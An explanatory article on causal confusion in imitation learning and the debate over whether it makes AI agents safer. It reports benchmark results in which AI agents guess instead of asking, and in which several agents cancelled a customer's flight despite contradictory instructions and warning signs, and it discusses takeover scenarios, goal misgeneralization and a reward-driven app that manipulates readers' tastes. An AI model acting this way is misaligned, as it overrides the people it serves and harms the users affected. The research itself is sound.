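# Does confounded imitation make AI agents safer, or only less predictable?

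## How copying recorded behavior can mislead an agent about cause and effect

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone else doing it, usually a skilled person. Engineers have used it to train driving software, robot arms and, with some qualification, chatbots. In its simplest form, called behavior cloning, they train a model to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded situation, then let the model act on its predictions.

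Behavior cloning, which trains an agent to copy recorded behavior, has a well-known weakness. A record shows which things went together while the demonstrator was in charge, but not which caused the others, and a model can predict well without learning the causes. When a third factor links the demonstrator's actions to cues or outcomes in the record, behavior cloning from that record is confounded imitation. The resulting agent can get cause and effect wrong in ways that don't show up until it acts. People who study the risks of AI have drawn opposite conclusions from this.

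### Behavior cloning, and language models as a case of it

To train a model to copy recorded behavior, engineers collect pairs of situations and actions, such as a camera image and what the driver did with the wheel and pedals at that instant. They then adjust the model until it gives high probability to the recorded actions. Formally, training minimizes the sum of −log π(a|s) over all the pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability the model gives to action a in situation s. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace the idea to work by Widrow and Smith in 1964. Much of its appeal is practical, since a half-trained car doesn't have to learn by having accidents in traffic.

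In pretraining, the first stage of its training, a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people have written. This is behavior cloning, with the same loss, if we treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the writer's action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list text generation next to robotics and autonomous driving as a use of imitation learning. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe behavior cloning as the counterpart of next-token prediction in sequential decision making. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, describes prompting GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to behave like an agent as cloning every demonstration-like passage in its training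 data at once.

Language models resemble cloned drivers in their training objective, but the comparison has limits. The survey *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) calls pretraining only "arguably" imitation. It contrasts pretraining with the "true imitation" that Tomasello and colleagues described in children, who learn in a social setting that a text corpus lacks. Developers also train their models further after pretraining, often on text the models produced, so a finished chatbot is not a pure clone of anybody. But the confusion about cause and effect comes from the training objective and the records, which language models and cloned drivers have in common.

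### Confounders, interventions and distribution shift

Kirk and Krueger (2022), in *Causal Confusion as an Argument Against the Scaling Hypothesis*, give the example of someone who wears shorts and buys ice cream when the sun is out. An observer who sees the clothes and the purchases, but not the weather, will find that shorts predict ice cream fairly well. The sun is a confounder, a factor that influences two things and so makes them correlate even though neither causes the other. In Kirk and Krueger's illustrative numbers, a person in shorts buys ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 25% of the time otherwise. A model that cannot see the weather can only learn a blend of the two figures, which depends on how sunny the recorded days were.

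The blend is an adequate forecast for someone who only watches, but it misleads an ice-cream seller who acts on it by handing out free shorts on a gray day. Handing out shorts is an intervention, written do(shorts). An intervention sets something from outside, so it carries no evidence about what would normally have caused it. People are wearing these shorts because the seller gave them out, not because it is sunny, so the shorts no longer indicate sunshine and sales will be lower than the seller expects.

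Causal diagrams show the same thing with arrows from causes to effects. Intervening on a variable erases every arrow pointing into it but leaves the arrows pointing out. P(y|x) is the probability of y after seeing x, and P(y|do(x)) is the probability of y after bringing x about. These probabilities can therefore be very different when there is a confounder.

This problem is acute for cloned agents because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. Unlike a model that sorts photographs, a cloned driver influences what it sees next, so it has to handle situations produced by its own driving rather than by the human's. Small steering errors add up, the car drifts to a part of the lane where no human ever drove, and the recordings offer no guidance there. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and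 colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this drift from confounding, since it occurs even when the record leaves nothing out. When there is confounding, correlations that held only because the expert was acting also stop holding once the clone acts instead.

### A misleading cue in plain view

In the standard illustration, from de Haan and colleagues, two networks with the same design learn to drive by imitating the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up whenever the driver presses the brake. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recorded braking closely, but only the network with the masked dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learned to brake only when the light is on.

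That rule fits the record because braking lasts a while. A driver who stops for a pedestrian keeps the pedal down through many frames of video, and the brake light is on in all but the first few. A rule that follows the light is therefore right in almost every frame and wrong only when braking begins, which is a small fraction of the data. In the formal account, the confounder is the previous moment. What the driver saw and did an instant ago determines whether the light is on now, and it is also correlated with what the driver does now, because the pedestrian is still there.

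When the clone drives, the brake light depends on the clone's own previous action. The clone has not braked, so the light is off, and because the light is off, the clone continues not to brake, even though the pedestrian is in full view the whole time.

This is causal misidentification, also called causal confusion, in which an agent relies on a visible correlate of the demonstrator's action instead of its cause. Switching the light on and off by hand would expose the error, because the human driver's braking would not change. Ordinary recordings contain no such intervention, and with n visible features, the driver could have been responding to any of 2ⁿ combinations of them. Testing the clone on new recordings does not expose the error either, because the light and the pedal go together in those as well. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and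 colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern as low error on recorded data followed by poor performance in deployment.

Oddly, an agent misled in this way performs worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in simulated control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the model's input. Researchers are still developing remedies. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses recordings of human gaze during training to steer the model toward the parts of the image that mattered to the person.

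### A fact missing from the record

A clone can also go wrong because of what the record omits, even when no visible cue is misleading. Vuorio and colleagues imagine human drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down on icy days, even where the ice is invisible. The recordings include the camera images and the driving, but not the forecast. In those recordings, fast driving is good evidence of a dry road, since drivers who knew about the ice went slowly. If a clone happens to drive fast and interprets its own speed as it would a human driver's, it will infer that there is no ice.

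In *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind technical report, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) say an agent is self-deluded when it treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact, as if an informed demonstrator had chosen that action. They reduce the problem to a game small enough to work through by hand.

There are two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. In every recorded round someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. The record lists the box and its contents but leaves out what the expert heard. Write Θ for the box that holds the prize, A for the box opened, and O for the outcome, with +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. Then:

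- P(Θ=1) = P(Θ=2) = 1/2.
- The expert always plays A = Θ.
- O = +1 if A = Θ, and O = −1 if not.

Every entry in the record shows a box and then a prize. About half show box 1, and the rest show box 2.

Now the clone plays, without knowing Θ. It has to choose before it sees anything, so its probability of opening box 1 is the expert's, averaged over the two arrangements:

P(A=1) = P(A=1|Θ=1)·P(Θ=1) + P(A=1|Θ=2)·P(Θ=2) = 1·½ + 0·½ = ½

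The same sum for box 2 also gives ½. The clone therefore picks a box at random, and no uninformed player could do better.

The error comes in the next step. Suppose the coin lands on box 1. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the model's probability that the prize is in box 1 becomes

P(Θ=1|A=1) = P(A=1|Θ=1)·P(Θ=1) / P(A=1) = (1·½) / ½ = 1

and its prediction for the outcome follows:

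P(O=+1|A=1) = P(O=+1|Θ=1, A=1)·P(Θ=1|A=1) + P(O=+1|Θ=2, A=1)·P(Θ=2|A=1) = 1·1 + 0·0 = 1

If the coin had landed on box 2, the same steps would have led the clone to conclude that the prize was in box 2. So P(O=+1|a) = 1 whichever box it picks. The clone predicts the prize with certainty but finds a frog half the time. A neural network can arrive at the same prediction without working through these steps one by one, because its training data contains only prizes.

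For the right answer, treat the choice as an intervention. The clone chose without knowing Θ, so the arrow from Θ to A is gone and the choice says nothing about where the prize is. P(Θ=1|do(A=1)) is just P(Θ=1), or ½. The arrow from A to O remains, since opening a box still determines what one finds. That gives

P(O=+1|do(A=1)) = P(O=+1|Θ=1, A=1)·P(Θ=1) + P(O=+1|Θ=2, A=1)·P(Θ=2) = 1·½ + 0·½ = ½

The two calculations differ only in their weights on Θ. In the first, the clone's own coin toss has changed those weights from ½ and ½ to 1 and 0.

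The model learned the record accurately. When the expert chooses a box, the prize is certain to be in it, so P(O=+1|a) = 1 is a correct forecast. The same probability is wrong when the agent chooses, but nothing in the record shows whether it holds for the agent's own choices. Ortega and colleagues point out that if opening a box caused the prize to be inside it, the prize would be certain to be there even for a box picked at random. That world would generate the same record, so the agent needs other information to know which world it is in.

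### Why rich observations shrink the problem

The delusion depends on Θ being hidden. If the clone could see where the prize was, it would copy the expert perfectly. Conditioning and intervening would then give the same prediction, because the clone would learn nothing new about Θ from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues note that many real settings come close to this, because the observations more or less contain the missing fact.

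A partly reliable clue reduces the clone's overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the frog croaks before the choice, and the croak indicates the correct box 90% of the time. A clone trained on records that include the croak will open the indicated box 90% of the time and the other box 10% of the time, so it finds the prize in 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.1 = 82% of rounds. It still predicts the prize with certainty, so its overconfidence is 18 percentage points, down from 50 without the croak. With a perfectly reliable croak, it would be zero.

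Over many rounds, the outcomes also become clues to the hidden fact, so it matters whether the clone gives them enough weight. Vuorio and colleagues say that, as a general rule, the delusion is small when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from how the world responds, and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. Ortega and colleagues illustrate a large delusion with five slot machines. One pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

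Suppose a clone plays a machine and loses. The loss should divide the odds that this machine is the good one, relative to each of the others, by three (a good machine loses with probability 0.25, a bad one with 0.75). But the clone also counts its own choice as evidence, and in the record that choice is six times as likely if the machine is the good one (0.6 against 0.1). Together, the choice and the loss double the odds. The clone's probability that the machine is good rises from 1/5 to 1/3, when it should fall to 1/13. The clone therefore grows more confident in a bad machine every time it plays it, win or lose. In one of the twenty-round runs Ortega and colleagues published, the clone played the same wrong machine nineteen times and won five times. When they treated its past choices as interventions instead, the clone came to favor the good machine in all three runs. These six runs only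 illustrate the effect, but the arithmetic explains them.

In a conversation with a language model, the hidden fact is whatever the writers of the training text knew or intended but did not write down. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers. The customer says it's tacos, the assistant agrees, and at the next request it announces cheeseburgers again. The first announcement would have been good evidence about the menu if it had come from an employee who had seen it. The model's announcement is not evidence about the menu, yet it stays in the conversation and influences what comes next. A long and specific prompt reduces this effect, and Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible wherever the observations make the task and the expert's intentions clear.

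A clone can make mistakes even when it sees everything the demonstrator saw. Gao also describes a demonstrator who is better at mental arithmetic than the clone. The clone uses a calculator just as rarely as the demonstrator, so it gets more sums wrong.

### One confusion or two

Discussions of AI risk often treat the brake light and the boxes as examples of the same problem. Kirk and Krueger call self-delusion "a perfect example of causal confusion". But a footnote in *Shaking the foundations*, by Ortega and colleagues, calls self-delusion "unrelated" to the problem that arises from observational confounding. The footnote cites other papers, not the 2019 one by de Haan and colleagues, but the brake light fits the footnote's description of confounding. Vuorio and colleagues, including de Haan, later made the same distinction. They write that the 2019 paper assumed an agent that sees the full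 state of its surroundings, so it does not apply when the agent has to infer a hidden fact.

Calling the two problems "unrelated" is probably too strong. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, fit both into one mathematical framework by treating the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. But they stress that the problems differ in practice, and that difference is what matters for judging risk. The cloned driver had everything it needed in the image, and masking the dashboard was enough to fix it. Masking doesn't help the player of the box game, which will still predict a prize when its own choice is hidden, because the record contains only prizes. The driver does worse than it could have with the information it had, whereas the box player's first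 move is as good as any uninformed player's could be, and only its expectations after that move are wrong.

Real records can mislead an imitator in several ways at once. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an airline's pricing staff know about seasonal patterns and outside events that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, unknown to the staff when they set their margins, also affect the recorded prices. A program that clones those prices lacks some of the staff's knowledge and also copies the cost-driven swings as though the staff had intended them.

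### What "safer" could mean

Optimists about confounded imitation think that confusion about cause and effect limits how competent, and therefore how dangerous, an imitating agent can become. Critics reply that a confused agent still acts, that its failures are hard to predict, and that it may correct its confusion by interacting with the world.

People disagree about whether confounded imitation makes agents safer partly because "safer" can mean that an agent is less able to do harm, that it is less likely to do harm, or that its behavior is easier to anticipate. The cloned driver is safer in the first sense, because a car that brakes only when it is already braking would be bad at carrying out any demanding plan. It is less safe in the second sense, because it is more likely to run someone over. Whether anyone can anticipate the accident depends on what they know about the car. An engineer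 who has noticed that it relies on the brake indicator light can predict almost to the frame when it will fail to stop, while a colleague who has seen only the test scores will expect it to drive well.

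## The optimists' case: confusion limits what an imitator can achieve

Optimists argue that a system trained only to imitate will stay confused about cause and effect, however much data its developers collect. They conclude that an agent this confused could not carry out the long plans that a catastrophe would require.

Hardly anyone defends the whole argument. The people who developed the parts about data and about acting did not conclude that imitators are safe, and the main published defense of imitation relies on different reasons.

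### Why more of the same data does not help

The obvious remedy for the ice-cream seller's mistake is to collect more data, from more places. Kirk and Krueger argued that this fails as long as the record omits the weather. Suppose people in shorts buy ice cream 90% of the time in sunshine and 10% of the time otherwise (a rounder number than Kirk and Krueger's 25%). In one town, the sun is out on 80% of the days when people wear shorts. In a gloomier town, it is out on only 20% of them. The share of shorts-wearers who buy ice cream is then:

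- Sunny town: 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.1 = 74%
- Gloomy town: 0.2·0.9 + 0.8·0.1 = 26%

A model given only clothes and purchases, with equal amounts of data from both towns, will predict 50%, which is 24 points too low in the sunny town and 24 points too high in the gloomy one. Another million days of data from each town won't change the prediction, because 50% already fits the combined data as well as any single number can. If three quarters of the data comes from the sunny town, the model will predict 62%, which is closer to the truth there but further from it in the gloomy town.

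In general, if x is the clothing, y the purchase and z the weather, then

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,z)·P(z|x)

where the sum runs over the kinds of weather. The first factor is the same everywhere. The second depends on the climate, and the model has absorbed whatever climate its training data happened to have.

Recording the town's name would fix the forecasts, since the model could then learn 74% for one town and 26% for the other, but it would not fix the seller's decision. Suppose 60% of days in the sunny town are sunny, and shorts don't themselves affect anyone's appetite for ice cream. If the seller hands out shorts to everyone every day, 0.6·0.9 + 0.4·0.1 = 58% of people will buy, the same as without the giveaway, while a model given the town's name still predicts 74%.

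Kirk and Krueger argue that a model can't get its error close to zero when a cause is hidden. Some uncertainty about the purchases always remains, and training favors any cue that reduces it, including the shorts. They are answering people who expect a large enough model to escape this confusion, because the true causal story is also the best explanation of the data and a model with near-zero error must have found it.

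Their answer is less convincing for language models than for a model trained on a table with two columns. A large body of text mentions sunscreen, umbrellas and the time of year, so a model could often infer the weather. Much of the text also explains causes outright, so a model might learn from it directly that hot weather sells ice cream. In the discussion after the essay, one of the two conceded that models would probably learn to imitate how people talk about causes, but doubted that they would apply what they had learned reliably.

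Kirk and Krueger thought causal confusion was more likely to stop AI systems from reasoning with human concepts than from becoming highly competent. That would make it a bigger problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, than for ability.

### How a perfect predictor can be a poor agent

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) showed that even a model that predicts the people in its records as well as possible can be a poor agent, for two reasons.

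One is self-delusion, as when a language model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper and then treats its own guess as evidence.

The other is predictor-policy incoherence, in which an agent chooses actions as if a less able agent will make its later moves. It can arise from a common way of turning a predictor into an agent. Developers train a model on records of many players, good and bad, with a label at the start of each record giving the game's result. To get good play, they set the label to "won" and let the model predict the moves. The model then plays as winners usually did, even when another move would give it a better chance of winning.

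Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best strategy. A player who opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever the next two cards are. A player who opens with a diamond and plays a heart later always loses.

Now train a model on players who choose every card at random:

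- P(opens with a diamond and wins) = ½·½·½ = 1/8
- P(opens with a heart and wins) = ½·½ = 1/4
- P(opened with a diamond | won) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

Only a third of the winners opened with a diamond, so the model, with its label set to "won", opens with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always wins, because it then plays two more diamonds, as every winner who opened that way did. When it opens with a heart, it wins half the time. Overall it wins 1/3·1 + 2/3·1/2 = 2/3 of its games, while a perfect player wins all of them.

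Random players win a quarter of the time when they open with a diamond and half the time when they open with a heart. The model would do better to open with a diamond, because it would get the next two cards right. But its training data contain only games by random players, so its choice of opening reflects how they fared. Douglas and colleagues call such agents "overly conservative", because they avoid plans that work only if several good moves follow one another. Even with a larger model or more games by random players, the model would still open with a diamond one third of the time.

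They also give a formal measure. Write π(a|s) for the probability that a player takes action a in situation s, and R = 1 for a win. The incoherence of π is

κ(π) = Σ D_KL( P(a|s, R=1) ‖ π(a|s) )

where the sum runs over situations and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At the opening of the card game, for instance, it compares the winners' 1/3 and 2/3 with the random players' 1/2 and 1/2. The measure is zero if the players who win choose their moves just as the players in general do.

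The handicap grows with the length of the plan, as the optimists' argument requires. If the game lasts ten rounds, a player who opens with a diamond must play ten diamonds in a row to win, which a random player does once in 1,024 games. Among the winners, the share who opened with a diamond falls to 1 in 257, and the model wins barely more than half its games. With n rounds the share is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ⁻²), so it roughly halves with every round added.

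Even so, the model does better than the players it learned from, who win only 3/8 of their three-round games. It also improves quickly if some of them are competent. If one player in ten always plays diamonds and the rest play at random, 49% of the winners in the three-round game opened with a diamond. If the records also show which players were the experts, developers can ask for expert play and the problem disappears. Douglas and colleagues therefore expect trouble mainly where developers can't direct the model to simulate a competent agent, or where the agents in the data relied on information the model doesn't have. Optimists can accept this without giving up much of their case, because there are no records of experts successfully taking over the world for a model to imitate.

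### From a poor agent to a safe one

Optimists then argue that this poor performance makes an agent safer. Taking control of a country's power grid, and keeping it while people try to take it back, would require many steps, each depending on the actual results of the earlier ones. An agent is poorly suited to this if it treats its guesses as established facts and avoids opening moves that work only when followed by good ones.

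The online essay *Why I think scaling laws will continue to drive progress* says that to act well, a model needs P(X|do(A)), the probability of X if it intervenes to do A, which is not what it learns to predict from a fixed set of text. The essay also describes a text predictor as limited by the intelligence of the people who wrote the text, but treats this as a reason to expect further progress once developers let models learn from interaction.

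Formal results support the idea that competence requires causal knowledge. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that stays close to the best achievable result across a large set of changes in its surroundings must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. An agent without such a model must therefore do badly after at least some of those changes. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that harder goals require more accurate predictions.

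These theorems give the optimists only limited support. They concern agents that cope with a broad range of changes or goals, but someone could still do great harm with an agent that handles only a narrow range well. Richens and Everitt also suggest, more speculatively, that training a model to do well across many domains gives it an incentive to learn causes. If so, very diverse training data might remove the confusion that Kirk and Krueger expected it to leave in place.

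Imitators can go wrong on long plans even when nothing is hidden from them. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous* covers tasks such as steering, where an action can take any value in a range. It proves that in some of these tasks, any smooth imitator that follows fixed rules makes errors that grow exponentially with the task's length, relative to its errors on the expert's data. This happens even if the system being controlled tends to settle down after a disturbance. The result does not cover imitators that draw on their memory of earlier steps, as language models do, so it is better evidence about robots than about chatbots.

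Kirk's claim went further than any of these results. A reader had suggested that a superintelligent AI might still be confused about causes in a way that mattered to human survival. Kirk replied that a system deserving the name AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can) would almost by definition not be causally confused. An optimist can infer that a causally confused system is not yet AGI, and so lacks the abilities people fear most. But a definition can't show how long the confusion will last. Kirk argued that training on fixed data might fail to produce AGI, which leaves open whether another kind of training would succeed.

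### Safety from confusion and safety from resemblance

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, the main published defense of imitation, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator would be safe because it would resemble people. Their argument does not depend on confusion. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from a person, and an imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation.

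This argument is hard to reconcile with the optimists' argument, because Cohen and Hutter rely on the imitation being good, while optimists about confusion rely on it going wrong once the imitator starts to act. The car that brakes only when its brake light is on resembles a human driver in the recordings, but when it drives itself it can fail to brake for a pedestrian.

Some readers of Cohen and Hutter objected that people may have failed to take over the world because they lacked the means, not the desire. One reader accepted the paper's conclusion anyway, reasoning that imitation was unlikely to make an AI extremely powerful. This is close to the optimists' view, but the same reader thought that relying on an AI's weakness was unsound in the long run.

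One argument in the paper relies more directly on the predictor's ignorance of cause and effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had suggested that a very good predictor might need an internal part that decides what to think about, with accurate prediction as its goal, and that this part might try to seize resources in the outside world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would need beliefs about what its choices do, and that two sets of beliefs would fit its experience equally well. The simpler is that its choices affect only the computation that produces the next prediction, and the more complicated is that they also affect the world outside the computer. Its choices have never had a visible effect outside before the computation finished, so it would have no reason to adopt the more complicated beliefs, even if it knew a great deal about the world.

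The limit on the agent's understanding here comes from a preference for simple explanations, not from a confounder. But like the optimists' case, the argument assumes a system whose only job is to predict what a person would do. Cohen and Hutter contrast such systems sharply with agents trained to plan over the long term, which they consider a real danger to humanity.

Cohen had earlier worked on making faithful imitation safer without relying on confusion. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe an imitator that can query the demonstrator about what to do, and does so less and less often as it learns. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, there is a limit on how likely it can be with the imitator in charge. The guarantee requires a demonstrator who is available to answer, which an imitator trained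 on old recordings does not have.

In 2024, ScienceBlog reported that researchers at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt had found that language models could not master new skills without explicit instruction. The headline was *Large Language Models Pose No Existential Threat, Study Finds*. This was also an argument from limited ability to safety, but it concerned how models acquire skills, not confounders.

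### What the argument has to assume

Put together, the case for safety from confusion needs at least these premises:

1. The record leaves out causes that matter, and the model can't work them out from other clues or from what people have written about them.
2. Developers can't get around the problem by having the model copy experts who already know how to carry out the dangerous plan.
3. Doing great harm takes a long plan, and the agent must know what its own actions cause in order to carry it out.
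4. Training stops at imitation, and the agent doesn't learn from the results of its own actions afterwards.
5. Nobody builds a more capable system by other means.

Even if confusion firmly limits what imitators can achieve, it doesn't limit systems that learn without imitating. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became far stronger than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. The argument could therefore show at most that one kind of AI is safe.

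The most important premise is that training stops at imitation, because the arguments about data and acting both concern a model that has seen only what others did. A seller who hands out shorts for a few weeks can see that sales haven't changed. The card player can learn from its own games, and Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining it on the games it wins leads, in the limit, to perfect play. They also suggested that developers might sometimes preserve the handicap on purpose.

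After training a leading language model to imitate, developers train it further by rewarding some of its outputs over others. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), which Cohen and Hutter, who defend imitation as safe, wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, therefore describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents. A penalty keeps each model from moving too far from a base model that only predicts. The optimists' argument applies in full to the base model, but it applies to the finished product only to the extent that the later training leaves the confusion in place.

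## The critics' case: a confused agent still acts, and gives no warning

Critics worry about what a confused agent does, whereas the optimists' argument is about what it can't achieve. A clone holds back for lack of knowledge only as often as its demonstrators did. When it lacks a fact they knew, it acts as if it knew that fact too.

### Guessing instead of asking

Leo Gao argues in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that a model trained to imitate a demonstrator can ask too few questions. People rarely ask about things they already know, so if the demonstrator has more common sense than the model, the recordings will contain few questions about common-sense matters. The model will then ask equally few, even though it needs the answers more.

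What it does instead follows from a basic rule of probability. Write x for an action, and h for a possible value of the fact that the demonstrator knew and the clone doesn't. Then

P(x) = Σ P(x|h)·P(h)

where the sum runs over the possible values of h. P(x|h) is how a demonstrator who knows h behaves, P(h) is how likely that value is given everything the clone can see, and P(x) is how the clone behaves.

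The right-hand side also describes an agent that picks a value of h at random, with probability P(h), and then does what a demonstrator would do after observing that value. This agent takes each action with exactly the same probability as the clone. So whatever goes on inside the clone, it behaves as if it makes up the missing fact and then acts as confidently as someone who had seen it, and the made-up fact can differ from one run to the next.

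For a small experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on answers from two invented characters. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, Bob did the reverse, and each began by giving a name. The trained model's responses opened with Alice's name about half the time and Bob's the other half, then answered or refused as that character would. The hidden fact was who was speaking, and the opening name revealed the model's guess, but most clones give no such sign of theirs.

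### Why nobody notices

Gao says that this failure gives no warning. Developers can try to give the model everything the demonstrator knew, but people rely on a great deal that they never write down. If the developers forget something, the model will guess and continue without flagging the omission.

The training objective does not discourage this, because it rewards the clone for matching the demonstrator's confidence rather than for calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Gao therefore expected even a superhuman clone to have the problem. He also thought it already caused many of the confident false statements made by GPT-2 and GPT-3.

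Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured something close to this in a language model that solves math problems. Working unaided, the model used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" 182.5 times per response on average. When the researchers showed it a correct solution first, it used them 8.8 times. (The aided responses were also about a seventh as long, so these words became three times rarer relative to length, not twenty times.)

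The researchers then trained the model on 800 of its correct aided responses and tested it without aid. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition, fell from 55% to 20%. Training on 800 correct unaided responses instead lowered it only to 51%. The model had learned to write like someone who already has the answer, though some of the loss may come from writing less. Checking the training responses for errors would not have revealed the problem, because they were all correct.

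Gao also describes the reverse case, in which the model has more information than the human. The clone then gathers information it doesn't need, because the human needed it, and makes a decision no better than the human's. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could lead people to underestimate the model's knowledge. This is a problem for the optimists, who take poor performance as a sign of limited ability, because a clone may perform poorly when it copies someone less able. A single model can also be overconfident in one subject and fail to use its knowledge in another.

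### What a guess can cost

In the original game with the prize and the frog, guessing did no harm because an uninformed player had no better option. Now suppose the prize is worth +1, the frog is worth -10, and a player can look inside a box before choosing, which subtracts 0.1 from the score. The expert in the recordings never looked, because someone had always told him where the prize was.

- The clone opens a box at once and gets ½·1 + ½·(−10) = −4.5 on average.
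- An agent that takes its own ignorance into account looks first and gets 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

Even leaving both boxes shut would give 0. The clone earns less than the careful agent and releases a frog in half its rounds, so the same confusion makes it less competent and more harmful. As before, it expects a prize every time.

The clone would behave the same way if the penalty for finding the frog were 10,000, because no frog appears in the recordings, so they give no information about how bad one is. Better guessing doesn't make the clone safe either. Even when the frog's croak guides it to the prize in 82% of rounds, it averages 0.82·1 − 0.18·10 = −0.98 per round, so it would do better to walk away.

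*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives similar examples. In one, an agent chooses between two doors, one with gold behind it (+10) and one with a tiger (−100). Listening at the doors has a reward of −1 and, in the simplest version, reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows and never listens, so a clone of the expert has to guess. It averages −45, while an agent that listens gets 9, ignoring any discount for later rewards. A more practical example is a fruit-picking robot trained on human pickers, who feel whether a fruit is ripe. A robot without touch should look at a fruit it is unsure about from several sides before picking it, but the human pickers never demonstrate that.

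*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a task with a safe option, a locked door that always gives a reward of 1 to an agent that has learned its code. Of three unlocked doors, one gives a reward of 2 and the others each give a penalty of 2, and only the expert knows which is which. An agent trained to imitate the expert ignores the safe door and opens an unlocked one at random, for an average loss of two thirds. The paper proves more generally that, in each situation, a perfectly trained imitator follows the average of its teacher's behavior across all the situations the imitator can't distinguish from that one.

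Guessing a fact and acting on it can be a good strategy. Ortega and colleagues point out that it amounts to Thompson sampling, a method of learning by trial and error. But that method needs an agent that learns properly from the outcomes, and it suits cases where early mistakes do little harm. In the examples above, mistakes do serious harm, and the expert is assumed never to be in doubt. If some of the demonstrators had been in doubt and looked first, the clone would sometimes look too. Language models learn from text full of people asking questions, so a language model will probably ask too seldom rather than never.

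### Whether recent agents ask

Recent AI agents ask for missing information too rarely. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled several essential details in each of a set of programming and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated colleague for the details, and guessing almost never worked. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 86% of the database tasks when given full information, but 17% when it had to decide whether to ask. The best of the four models, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 91% to 39%.

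Gao's argument predicts this behavior, but the result doesn't show that imitation causes it. Developers had trained these models further with rewards, and Trinh and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks give a lucky guess as much credit as a well-placed question. Rewards of that kind could teach an agent to guess even if imitation had not.

Another test suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 leading models pairs of nearly identical tasks, but something in one task of each pair made it wrong to go ahead. Among pairs where a model could do the ordinary task, the median model failed to hold back in 41% of cases. Seven models canceled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only during the work. In 74% of the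 failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen it in a tool's output and went ahead anyway. Those failures are hard to explain with Gao's argument, because the agent had the information.

### Skill in pursuit of the wrong thing

Kirk and Krueger list three possible consequences of causal confusion:

- **Incompetent predictions in new situations.** The model relies on correlations that no longer hold, like the ice-cream seller who expects free shorts to raise sales.
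- **Goal misgeneralization.** In a new situation, the model competently pursues something that only correlated with the intended goal in training.
- **Influence where none was intended.** The model earns more reward by changing parts of the world that its developers meant it to leave alone. Imagine a news app whose program earns a reward for every click. Its developers want it to find out what readers like, but it could also score well by changing their tastes.

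The optimists' case depends on the agent making incompetent predictions. In the other two failures, unintended influence and goal misgeneralization, the agent keeps its abilities and uses them badly. Unintended influence requires an agent trained with rewards, so it isn't a danger from a pure clone, but goal misgeneralization might be.

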